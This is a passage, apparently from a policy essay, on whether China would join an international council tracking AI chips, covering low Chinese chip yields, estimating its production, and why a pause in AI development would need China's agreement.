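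This policy is expensive for China. Hindustan Times reports that when Chinese fabs make advanced chips with older lithography machines, only about 40% of the chips work, compared with a usual yield of 80%. At the same cost per wafer, each working die would cost twice as much. If China's leaders accept that cost for the sake of independence, a council can't count on access to chips to persuade them to join. They might still join if they came to fear dangerous AI as much as dependence on the United States.

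If China did not join, a council could track its own members' chips but would have to estimate Chinese production from the machines and materials that Chinese fabs buy. China could also offer other countries chips without inspections, though its low yields limit how many it can spare. An allied council could still start with a registry and a small reserve despite these limits. A pause in AI development would need China's agreement, because Chinese companies could otherwise keep training models on chips the council had never inspected.
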